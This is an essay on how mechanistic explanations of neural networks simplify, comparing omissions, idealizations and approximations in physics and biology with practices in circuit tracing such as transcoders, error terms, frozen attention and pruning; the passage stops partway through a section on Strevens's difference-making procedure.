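# Idealized and Approximate Explanations of Neural Networks

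## What a mechanistic account of a neural network is, and why it must simplify

To explain something a neural network does, a mechanistic account describes the network's internal parts and how they interact. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that has gone by that name since 2020, write such accounts for networks that classify images or produce text. Every account is far simpler than the network. It omits some parts, describes others in ways that are not strictly true, and gets some outputs wrong. Physicists and biologists also accept explanations with these faults, and philosophers of science have long debated when such explanations still succeed.

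### What a network computes

A neural network is a function. Numbers go in, numbers come out, and between them lies a long run of simple arithmetic. The basic unit, loosely named after the nerve cell, takes a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a fixed number, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a simple rule to the sum. Under one common rule a negative sum becomes zero and a positive sum stays as it is:

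activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The multipliers w are the weights, which stay the same from one input to the next, and the result is the unit's activation, which changes with the input. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A training program, not a person, sets the value of each weight. It runs the network on many examples and, after each batch, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

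A language network processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each position in the text has its own list of numbers, and the layers update these lists one after another. Attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one to that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from their lists to the current position's list. At the end, the network gives a score to every possible next token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

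### Features, circuits and mechanisms

Single units are hard to build an explanation from because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes this as a core problem for attempts to read a network neuron by neuron. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation, often spread over many units, that go with some property of the input and that later layers use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers also use "feature" for the property itself, so a "curve feature" may be something in the network or something in the picture. The internal pattern is the relevant sense for a mechanism, since only the pattern acts on other parts of the network.

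A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. One of the cases Rabiza (2026) discusses in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI) is a study by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) of the image-recognition network InceptionV1. They studied units that respond to curved edges and traced their connections back to the input. According to Rabiza, they found that detectors of fine stripes feed detectors of rough lines, which feed detectors of lines and short curves, which feed the curve detectors. The team then tried to write the same steps into a new network from scratch.

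The best-known case in language networks concerns repetition. Given the text ABABA, a network will usually predict B. Olsson and colleagues (2022) attributed this to what they called induction heads. At each position, one head stores the previous token. A head in a later layer compares the current token, A, with those stored tokens and attends mostly to positions that follow an earlier A. It then raises the score of the token there, B.

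Both cases describe what philosophers call a mechanism: parts, and the things those parts do, in an arrangement that produces or sustains some phenomenon. With induction heads, the parts are the heads, their activities are matching and copying, the order of the layers supplies the arrangement, and the phenomenon is the prediction of B. Mechanisms also nest. The firing of a nerve cell can be a simple activity in an account of a brain region and a phenomenon in its own right in an account of ion channels. According to Rabiza, the descent stops at parts that the researchers in a field find unproblematic, and almost never at fundamental physics. Mechanists thus accept from the outset that a good explanation leaves a great deal unsaid. (Whether a network, which is a mathematical object, has "parts" in the sense in which a cell has them is less settled. Rabiza treats its units as abstractions of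 physical components in the hardware, and grants that the point needs more discussion.)

Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing a part, or replacing its activation with a fixed or average value, and seeing what changes. If induction heads produce the prediction of B, ablating them should sharply lower the score of B. Researchers can also ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains. An account's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the network does, by some stated measure.

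How faithful an account is depends heavily on the measure. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the account and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. For example, two programs can sort any list into the same order, one by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining item and the other by splitting the list, sorting each half and merging the results. A description of one program is behaviourally faithful to the other but wrong about how it works. Under the paper's definition, an account is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer are close to the network's.

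### Why the weights are not an explanation

By that definition, the best description is the complete list of weights together with the rules for using them, because it reproduces every activation and output. But a layer in which 1,000 units feed 1,000 others has a million weights. Reading them at one per second would take eleven and a half days, and the reader would learn nothing about why B follows A.

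Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and how that algorithm is implemented. They regard it as peculiar to the field that researchers know essentially everything about a network's implementation but are still looking for its algorithm. They also tie understanding to compression. On their account, understanding a set of observations means having something shorter from which one could reproduce them. Being shorter is not enough, they add, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

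A counting argument limits how much shorter an exact description of a network can be than its weights. If the weights take up n bits, they have 2ⁿ possible settings, but there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ descriptions shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one setting in 2ᵏ has an exact description that short. Fewer than one in a million, for example, can be shortened by more than twenty bits. But training gives networks regularities that an account can exploit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that result from training, and they call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

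Even if the conjecture is true, an account that a person can follow will be much shorter than the weights, so it must leave something out. If a network that adds numbers gets every sum right, "it adds" describes the outputs exactly but omits everything about how the network carries a digit. More often the short description is also a little wrong, either because somebody simplified on purpose or because the fit is inexact.

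### The ideal gas law and its corrections

Physics has a standard example of an explanation that is false in a known way and still works. For one mole of gas, the ideal gas law is PV = RT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the absolute temperature and R a constant. Physicists derive it by treating the molecules as points that exert no forces on one another and only bounce off the walls of the container. Pressure is the combined effect of these bounces. Halving the volume at the same temperature doubles the pressure, because molecules hit each patch of wall twice as often.

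Real molecules do interact. They take up room, they attract one another at short range, and they repel one another when they come closer still. Without the attraction no gas would ever condense into a liquid. In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes Diderik van der Waals put both effects into the equation:

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

Here b stands for the room the molecules take up and a for the strength of their attraction, and each gas has its own values. A more general correction, the virial expansion, adds a series of terms that grow as the gas becomes denser:

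PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

The first term, 1, gives the ideal gas law. B comes from interactions between pairs of molecules and C from groups of three, and both vary with temperature. Expanding van der Waals's equation in the same form gives B = b − a/RT. The volume the molecules take up (b) raises the pressure, and the attraction between them (a) lowers it.

NIST, the US standards institute, lists B = −15.30 cm³/mol and C = 1033.9 cm⁶/mol² for argon at 300 K (27 °C) in its *Index of Semiconductor Process Gases*. For nitrogen at the same temperature, it lists −4.8 and 1377. Solving the series for V with only these two terms gives the following corrections.

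| Gas at 300 K | Pressure | B/V | C/V² | PV/RT (ideal law: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 1 atm | −0.0006 | 0.000002 | 0.9994 |
| Argon | 100 atm | −0.065 | 0.019 | 0.954 |
| Nitrogen | 1 atm | −0.0002 | 0.000002 | 0.9998 |
| Nitrogen | 100 atm | −0.019 | 0.023 | 1.003 |

At ordinary pressure the ideal gas law overstates the volume of a mole of argon by 0.06 per cent, too little for most instruments to detect. At 100 atmospheres it gives 246 cm³ where the corrected figure is 235 cm³, an error of nearly 5 per cent. (NIST puts the uncertainty of argon's virial coefficients at 5 per cent for B and 10 per cent for C, enough to move the ratio of the corrected volume to the ideal one, 0.954, by about half a percentage point.) The law's assumption that molecules do not interact is equally false at both pressures, but it affects the volume much less at the lower one. The philosopher Michael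 Strevens has made explaining why it matters so little there a test case for his theory of explanation.

An account of a neural network can get the network's outputs right only because its errors happen to cancel on the inputs tested. The ideal gas law does this for nitrogen at 100 atmospheres. It is off by only 0.3 per cent, though the molecules are as crowded as argon's and interact all the time. The pair term lowers the result by about 2 per cent and the three-molecule term raises it by slightly more, so the two nearly cancel. Someone who checked only the volume would wrongly conclude that nitrogen molecules do not interact.

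The corrections are also approximate. Van der Waals's equation implies that PV/RT equals 0.375 for every gas at its critical point, the temperature and pressure at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. The critical values that NIST lists for argon give 0.291. Van der Waals's equation is closer to the truth than the ideal gas law, but it needs two extra constants for each gas.

### Stating what the account is to explain

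Whether the ideal gas law is good enough for argon depends on what it is used to predict or explain, and how accurately. It gives the volume to within 1 per cent at 1 atmosphere but not at 100 atmospheres, and it does not help explain why argon turns liquid. Whether an account of a neural network is good enough likewise depends on what it is meant to explain. Williams and colleagues stress that the search for a mechanism typically begins by describing the phenomenon, which includes carefully studying behaviour, edge cases and breakdowns.

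A full statement of a network's target behaviour specifies the measured output, the range of inputs, and the alternative with which the output is contrasted. The statement "The network continues repeated patterns" does not properly specify any of these.

How accurate an account is depends partly on which output it is judged by. If a network gives the token B a probability of 0.9 and an account of the network gives it 0.6, the account is exactly right about which token is most likely but off by a third on its probability. The range of inputs can matter just as much, because an account that works on random strings of repeated letters may fail on English prose, where grammar and meaning also affect the prediction.

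The contrast is easier to overlook. Asking why the network predicts B rather than Q, a letter that appears nowhere in ABABA, is different from asking why it predicts B rather than A. A head that raises the score of every token already in the text equally would help explain why B scores higher than Q, but not why B scores higher than A. Explaining that requires some part of the network that responds to order. Whether the head belongs to the circuit therefore depends on the contrast, so two researchers could ablate it, measure different contrasts, and report opposite results that are both right.

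### What a network offers that a gas or a brain does not

In most sciences, people simplify partly because they do not know the details. No one has a list of the positions and speeds of the molecules in a flask, or a complete wiring diagram of a working human brain with the strength of every connection. A neural network's complete low-level description is available to anyone who has the weights, though many companies keep theirs private. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that observations of a network are exact and its experiments perfectly repeatable. Researchers with the weights therefore cannot justify a simplified account by saying that the details are unknown, and they can run the network to see where its behavior and the account differ.

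Networks also allow experiments that physicists cannot do. A researcher can set any activation to any value, at any point in the computation, and leave everything else as it was, whereas nobody can switch off the attraction between argon molecules and keep the rest of their physics. Saphra and Wiegreffe see this freedom to intervene as the reason people can study networks rigorously in a way that they cannot study the human brain.

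Judging an account is still hard. A network with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets that might be the circuit, far too many to test one by one even when n = 100. Researchers can also set activations to values they never take on real inputs, and the resulting outputs may reveal little about how the network normally works. But researchers who disagree about a network can usually run another experiment, even when a similar dispute about a gas or a brain would stall for lack of data.

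### Two questions about representation

A mechanistic account represents a network, and the network, in some sense, represents the world. Either representation can be wrong when the other is right. For example, if a network wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, an account that traces this answer to the parts that produce it can still be entirely correct about the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Harding, list three conditions under which a pattern of activation represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so that inserting it when the input lacks the property causes predictable errors. These conditions help judge whether an account correctly describes the network, not how accurately the network represents the world. If an account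 labels a feature "curve" and the feature fails the conditions, the label is false.

### What counts as mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it produces, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers only the network, not the surrounding software that picks tokens, calls tools or combines several networks. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist; they contrast it with an epistemic explanation, which may help a person make predictions without corresponding to anything real. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the steps from input to output without gaps, rather than reporting a correlation, naming a purpose or citing a general law. A falsifiable explanation is one that some observation could refute.

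Many researchers use "mechanistic" more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses of the word, two of them technical and two that refer to a community of researchers. The broad technical use covers any study that describes a network's activations or weights, even one that reports only a correlation between some activation and the topic of a text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's causal requirement rules out such a correlation. That requirement is worth keeping when the question is whether an account explains, because a part that correlates with an output may play no role in producing it.

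The other demands are harder to keep unchanged. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude epistemic explanations, which they say typically use idealizations, so a strict reading of "ontic" would rule out any account that contains a deliberate falsehood. "Without a gap" would rule out any account that omits something. In physics, the same two rules would exclude the ideal gas law. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that a similar demand, for a complete path from input to output, already excludes most early work in the field. The induction-head account fails this demand because it does not cover how the network identifies ABABA as a repeating pair.

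Researchers also disagree about what an ontic account would have to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains one internal explanation, against which others can be measured. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true division into parts. They point out that sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for extracting features, yield more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings, and that there is no principled way to choose. If they are right, two accounts that divide the same network differently may both be sound, each for the behaviour it is meant to explain.

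In practice, Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not insist on the strict reading. They want explanations that compress, they ask for an approximately correct description of the network's algorithm, and they accept that the right level of precision depends on how the interpreter will use the explanation. Relaxing the standard in this way is sensible, but it means that an account no longer has to be true throughout, so someone has to decide which falsehoods it may contain.

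## Sorting omissions, distortions and approximations

An account of a network usually simplifies in several ways at once, and a reason that justifies one simplification may not justify another. It helps to list the simplifications and classify each one before judging the account. An omission leaves out a detail without stating anything false. An idealization is a deliberate falsehood about the network, included to help explain it. An approximation is a statement that is meant to be true but is off by some amount.

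*SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024), a paper on explanations of machine-learning systems, illustrates idealization with the map of the London Underground. The map leaves out most of the streets overhead, which is an omission. It also shows straight lines where the designers knew the tunnels bend, which is an idealization. If a platform sign shows two minutes until the next train and the train arrives after 130 seconds, the sign was approximate. An unintended falsehood is a mistake, and none of the justifications below covers it.

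Omissions easily turn into idealizations. A description of a falling stone can leave out the air and still be true. But an equation for the stone's speed that leaves out the air's drag sets it to zero, which is false. Similarly, "these ten heads contribute to the prediction" may be true, while "these ten heads produce the prediction" is false if an eleventh also contributes.

### An inexact description or a different system

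Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, separates the two terms by what each refers to. An approximation, for him, is an inexact description of the target itself. An idealization is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. His example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the drag, the speed v follows

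dv/dt = g − kv

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small, the first term, gt, is nearly right early in the fall. With g = 9.8 m/s² and k = 0.1 per second, it is 5 per cent too high after one second and 58 per cent too high after ten. As a statement about this body, v = gt is an approximation. The formula is exactly true of a second body, the same mass falling in a vacuum, and that body is the idealization.

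Norton's usage fits the definition above, since "this body meets no resistance" is false of the real body but true of the body in the vacuum. He also warns that a fictitious system has properties besides the one it was introduced for, and that sometimes it cannot exist at all. For example, a colony of bacteria grows roughly as n(0)e^(kt). This law ignores the fact that bacteria come in whole numbers, so it fits larger colonies better. But a colony of infinitely many bacteria would not obey the law perfectly, because its growth equation would read "infinity = infinity".

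In a subtler, geometrical case, a sphere of radius 1 is stretched further and further in one direction. Its shape approaches an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio of surface area to volume is 2, but its own ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. An estimate based on the cylinder would still be about 15 per cent too low, however far the sphere was stretched. Norton concludes that one can always demote an idealization to an approximation, by keeping the inexact description and discarding the imagined system, but cannot always promote an approximation to an idealization.

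Whether a stand-in works also depends on the property in question. In another of Norton's examples, a clay brick is a good stand-in for a wooden block for studying how the block stacks, but a bad one for studying how it floats.

### Reasons for idealizing

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg sorted idealizations into three types by the goals behind them. In *Idealization* (2014), Elliott-Graves and Weisberg argued that idealization is not a unified concept and that each type has its own justification.

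Galilean idealization distorts a system to make a problem tractable. Weisberg drew the idea from Ernan McMullin's 1985 account of Galileo. Having no vacuum, Galileo studied falling bodies where resistance was lowest and assumed that a vacuum would make little difference. Weisberg holds that scientists who idealize this way want a complete and accurate description in the end, and should remove the distortion once better computers or mathematics allow it. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, read McMullin as requiring only that theory supply a principled way to remove the distortion, whether or not anybody does so.

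Sullivan describes a shortcut of this kind that failed. In 2021 the Dutch health institute, RIVM, built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the shortcut was later dropped. A real need to save computation can explain why a simplification was made, but it doesn't show that the result is unaffected.

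Minimalist idealization keeps the core causes of a phenomenon and distorts only the rest. Modelers don't expect to remove these distortions, because a fuller description would obscure the causes that matter. Michael Strevens defends a view of this kind, on which the false parts of a good model indicate factors that make no difference. For example, the ideal gas law leaves out collisions between molecules, which make no difference at low pressure. A minimalist idealization is no longer justified if one of the distorted factors turns out to make a difference.

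In multiple-models idealization, scientists build several incompatible models of the same thing without expecting to settle on one. This is justified because their goals conflict. A more precise model, for example, is usually less general. Weisberg's example is the US National Weather Service, which uses three incompatible models because together they predict best. The example fits a little awkwardly, since the three models share one goal. Walmsley makes a related complaint in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, arguing that Weisberg's category mischaracterizes ensemble modelling, in which forecasters and others combine the results of many models. Still, the category suits networks well if, as Williams and colleagues suspect, a network has no single true division into parts. In that case, researchers go wrong only when they combine premises from two conflicting accounts into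 a single explanation.

Rohwer and Rice add a fourth kind, hypothetical-pattern idealization, for models that do not represent any particular system. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Animals of the same species often hold back when they fight over food or mates. This was puzzling, because selection seemed to favour individuals that fought harder, and biologists commonly answered that restraint was good for the species. In the game, two animals compete for something worth V, and an injury costs C, which is more than V. Hawks fight until they win or get hurt. Doves make a display and retreat if the other animal attacks. Two Hawks get (V − C)/2 each on average, two Doves get V/2 each, and a Hawk that meets a Dove takes V and leaves it nothing. If a fraction p of the population are Hawks, the two strategies do equally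 well when

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

which gives p = V/C. With V = 2 and C = 10, the population settles at one Hawk to four Doves, so selection on individuals is enough to keep most of them peaceful.

The game assumes an infinitely large population that reproduces asexually, random pairing, and payoffs that never change. Rohwer and Rice argue that biologists have no reason to remove these assumptions. The modeller wants to show that individual selection could produce restraint in many very different species, and if the model included the details of one species, it would no longer apply to the others. They say such a model is explanatory but is not an explanation. It does not support a claim about how restraint actually evolved in, say, red deer, which is a different question.

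### Putting the details back

A natural check on an idealization is to remove it and see whether the result still holds. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, examine McMullin's own example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr treated the nucleus as fixed and ignored relativity, although the electron moves fast enough for relativity to have a measurable effect. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity, and his version predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum. It reduces to Bohr's when the electron is much slower than light, so Bohr's main results did not depend on ignoring relativity. Both versions still treated the proton as a point without structure.

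Many philosophers think that requiring modellers to remove idealizations is too demanding. Knuuttila and Morgan argue in *Deidealization* that modellers cannot simply reverse the steps by which they idealized, since restoring a detail may require them to recompose or reformulate the whole model. Luo and Chua agree that nobody has a full description of any physical system to return to. To justify an idealized model within a certain range, they require only a comparison with a more realistic model, which may contain idealizations of its own.

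The objection about full descriptions largely does not apply to a neural network, because its weights are a full description of it. Researchers can replace part of an account with the part of the network it stands for and run the combination again. They can therefore usually remove an idealization, but doing so makes the account harder to understand.

### The replacement model in circuit tracing

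Real explanations mix omissions, distortions and approximations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic trace the steps by which a language network produces a particular token. They gave an 18-layer network the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". Their finished diagram has three main paths, in which features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying that word's first letter, and these promote "DAG".

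Besides attention heads, a language network has blocks of ordinary units, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, which process each position separately. Because single units are hard to interpret, the team trained a substitute for these blocks, a cross-layer transcoder, with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer network and up to 30 million for a larger one, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature reads the network's activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If y is the output of the network's own MLP and ŷ is the transcoder's version, training minimizes

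Σ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (a penalty on active features)

where the sum runs over layers and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Because of the penalty, only a few features are active at a time. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer network, the average was 88 per token, with a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. For Haiku the figures were 235 features and 21.7 per cent.

The replacement model is the network with transcoder features in place of its MLPs. It is an idealization in Norton's sense, and an unusual one, because it is a real system that researchers can run. Its most likely next token matched the 18-layer network's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The team kept only prompts that the network completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so 50 per cent is not the rate for ordinary text. Including easier prompts would probably raise the match rate.

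The substitution is Galilean in intent, since the team wants to reduce the error and larger transcoders do so. But even partial removal has a drawback, because features become more specific as transcoders grow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. A smaller transcoder has more general features but captures less of what the network does. This kind of trade-off justifies multiple models, and a researcher might reasonably keep a small transcoder for broad patterns and a large one for details. Removing the substitution altogether would bring back the original units and the problem it was meant to solve.

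The cross-layer design adds its own distortion. When the team used a separate transcoder for each layer on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they found a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapses all seven into features at layer 1. It also hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. Collapsing the repetition is a fair minimalist idealization when explaining why the network says "Denmark" rather than "Sweden", because the repetition may well make no difference to that choice. But the collapsed account is wrong about how the network builds up a strong signal. Separate transcoders would restore the steps, but the paths would be longer and more of the influence would be unexplained. The researchers use the term "replacement score" for the share of influence on the output that they could trace back to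 the input through features. In a pair of graphs for another prompt, this score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate ones.

Later work has improved the substitute a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary from layer to layer instead of fixing it for each layer. This raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 over 100 prompts, with 360 active features per token, but nearly two fifths of the influence still came from outside the features.

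### Error terms

A replacement that picks a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular token. For each prompt, the team therefore adds a correction at every layer, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong:

y = ŷ + (y − ŷ)

With this correction, and with attention and normalization fixed as described below, the local replacement model reproduces the network's output on that prompt exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same step, notes that the match holds only for the given input. The match is also not evidence that the features are right, because the equation holds for any ŷ, even if the transcoder outputs only zeros.

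When the graph describes a single run, an error term is an omission of a stated size. The researchers report how much is missing without claiming to know what it is, which is more honest than dropping the difference. But the error terms have no inputs in the graph, so anyone who uses the graph to predict the effect of changing a feature assumes that the errors would stay the same. The omission then becomes an idealization, because the network activity behind the errors could change too.

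Sometimes an explanation contains little besides error. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

Researchers can drop the error terms if the substitute is good enough. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generating network, with transcoders and used no error terms. On 512 prompts, the altered network produced pictures that were qualitatively the same as the original's, though not identical. *DifFRACT* concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. The similar pictures show that the altered network behaves like the original, but it could still produce them by different steps.

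### Frozen attention

Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns, the weights that set how much each position draws on the others. They record these weights from the network's own run and treat them as constants. They do the same with the normalization denominators, the numbers by which each layer rescales its input. On a fixed prompt, a feature's total input before its threshold is then a plain sum, in which a source feature with activity a, connected to the target by weight w, contributes a × w. Freezing these quantities allows each arrow in the graph to be read as one such contribution.

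The frozen attention values are correct for the run in question, and the account merely omits how they came about. The account becomes false when someone uses it to predict what would happen if a feature changed, because the change could also redirect attention. The team's steering experiments cannot reveal this error, because the researchers also hold attention at its old values when they suppress a feature in the network.

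The omission matters most when we want to explain why the network attends where it does. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the network attended to it, which is the step that induction heads explain. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answers B. The graph attributes the answer to a feature that is active after "(B)", but leaves out how the network recognized 1945 as correct. The researchers report many cases in which frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless".

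They regard freezing attention as a temporary simplification, so it is Galilean, but removing it takes a lot of computation. Attention depends on pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. With about a hundred active features at each position, a single pair of positions gives about 10,000 combinations for every attention head. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training transcoders, cites work on tracing attention through interactions between features. Frozen attention nevertheless remained in use in 2026, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a network that takes images as well as text.

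### Pruning, grouping and labelling

A full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. The team prunes it by keeping the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the most important nodes the graph accounts for. On one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, the 55-node graph produced by the default setting scored 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

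Pruning is an omission as long as the researchers claim only to show the main influences, and its justification is minimalist. It is easy to reverse, but the restored graph is harder to read. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps the 7,500 most influential features because the others are unlikely to matter and because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. The first reason is minimalist. The second is Galilean, since only it would disappear on a computer with more memory.

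The published diagrams are smaller still, because Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that mark a prompt as arithmetic. They do not measure how much of the behaviour the remaining parts could produce. Whether the omission does any harm depends on which contrast the diagram is meant to explain. The arithmetic features may not help explain why the network outputs 95 rather than 94, but they probably help explain why it outputs a number at all.

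By default, the graphs also show only active features. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why Haiku invents an answer about an unfamiliar person requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph leaves them out. Pruning less will not bring them back, because pruning did not remove them.

Finally, the researchers group similar features into a single labelled box. In the acronym example, they merged three features for different uses of "digital" because all that mattered was that the word starts with D. This minimalist omission works well for that prompt. The labels are approximations, and some were wrong. Judging from examples of text, the team mislabelled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They discovered the error only because arithmetic let them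 check every possible case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates part of the grouping, which saves labour but does not by itself make the labels more accurate.

### Can one judge the items separately?

Going through an account item by item assumes that the items can be separated. Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, objects to that assumption. He argues that many philosophers divide a model into accurate parts that explain and inaccurate parts that are harmless, but that models often do not divide this way.

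Circuit tracing partly supports the objection. The plain sums in the graph depend on the transcoder, the frozen attention and the frozen normalization together. If a researcher unfreezes attention and leaves the rest alone, the remaining arrows lose their original meaning. But researchers can also test all three together. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original network, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization causes much of the error in the size of the effects.

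Sorting the simplifications is still useful because it suggests where to look when such a test gives poor results. It cannot replace the test, because simplifications that are harmless separately may cause harm together.

### On or off, averages and toy networks

Researchers often describe a feature as on or off, although its activity is continuous. The minimalist defence of this idealization is that strength makes no difference once the feature is on. This defence can fail badly. To summarize how one feature drives another over many prompts, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the fixed weight between them, V, by a measure of how active they are together. One measure averages the source's activity over the prompts where the target is on. Another weights that average by how strongly the target is on. Suppose the target is at 0.1 and the source is at 5 on one prompt, while the target is at 10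 and the source is off on another. The on-or-off measure gives an average influence of 2.5V, and the weighted measure gives 0.05V. The team prefers the weighted version because weak activations often mix unrelated meanings.

Both measures also average over inputs, which can leave a strong connection out of the summary. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never on together, so both measures are zero. An average approximates the individual cases well when they are alike. Norton's warning about promotion also applies, because there may be no "average input" for an account to describe. For example, a feature that is at 10 on half the inputs and off on the rest has an average of 5, a value it never takes.

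Toy networks are small networks that researchers study in place of large ones. They are real systems, and like the clay brick, they can stand in for larger ones in some respects and not in others. For example, two-layer networks with attention heads and no MLPs use induction heads to continue "Aunt" with "Sally". This shows that a network could complete the name this way, much as the Hawk-Dove game shows that restraint could evolve. Showing that Haiku uses the same method requires evidence from Haiku, which researchers can sometimes get by comparing the two networks directly. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure of addition features in their 18-layer network and in Haiku, so the smaller network is a reasonable stand-in for studying how Haiku adds.

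The table sets out the practices in this section. Where the kind depends on how somebody uses the account, it gives both.

| Practice | Kind | Justification | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing MLPs with a transcoder | Galilean idealization; the fit is approximate | The original units are too hard to interpret | The replacement and the network respond differently to the same change |
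| Collapsing repeated steps across layers | Minimalist idealization | The repetition makes no difference to the target behaviour | Changing one of the hidden steps changes that behaviour |
| Using transcoders of different sizes | Multiple-models idealization | No single size is both general and detailed | An explanation combines incompatible features from both |
| Adding error terms | Omission for one run; idealization when predicting changes | The size of the gap stays visible | Most of the influence comes from error terms |
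| Freezing attention and normalization | Omission for one run; Galilean idealization when predicting changes | Influences become simple sums | The behaviour depends on where the network attends |
| Pruning the graph | Omission, with a minimalist justification | The missing parts have little influence | Ablating a missing part changes the target behaviour |
| Grouping and labelling features | Omission of differences; labels are approximations | The grouped features do the same job on this prompt | Grouped features have different effects, or a label predicts the wrong activity |
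| Treating activity as on or off | Minimalist idealization | Strength makes no difference above a threshold | The output changes with the strength |
| Averaging over inputs | Approximation | The inputs are alike in the relevant way | Effects cancel out, or no input resembles the average |
| Studying a toy network | Hypothetical-pattern idealization; minimalist if the large network shares the mechanism | It shows that a mechanism is possible | Somebody applies the result to a large network without checking it there |

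## Testing whether the simplified details make a difference

Researchers often defend a simplification by saying that the detail they left out or distorted makes no difference to the target behaviour. Michael Strevens's theory of explanation includes a procedure for checking such claims. The procedure is easy to apply to a gas but takes more care with a neural network, as the history of one well-studied circuit illustrates.

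### Strevens's procedure

In *Depth*, a summary of his book of the same name, Strevens (2011) says that to explain an event is to describe the causes that made a difference to whether it happened, leaving out those that affected only how it happened.

1. Write down a full causal model, which is a set of true statements about the causes that together entail that the window broke. The derivation must follow the route by which the causes acted. A falling barometer allows people to predict a storm, but it does not produce one, so it has no place in a causal model of the storm.
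2. Delete a statement and check whether the others still entail the break. The brick's colour goes at this step.
3. If deleting a statement would break the entailment, loosen it instead. "The brick weighed 2.1 kilograms" might become "the brick weighed more than one kilogram".
4. Stop when any further deletion or loosening would break the entailment. Everything left is a difference-maker.

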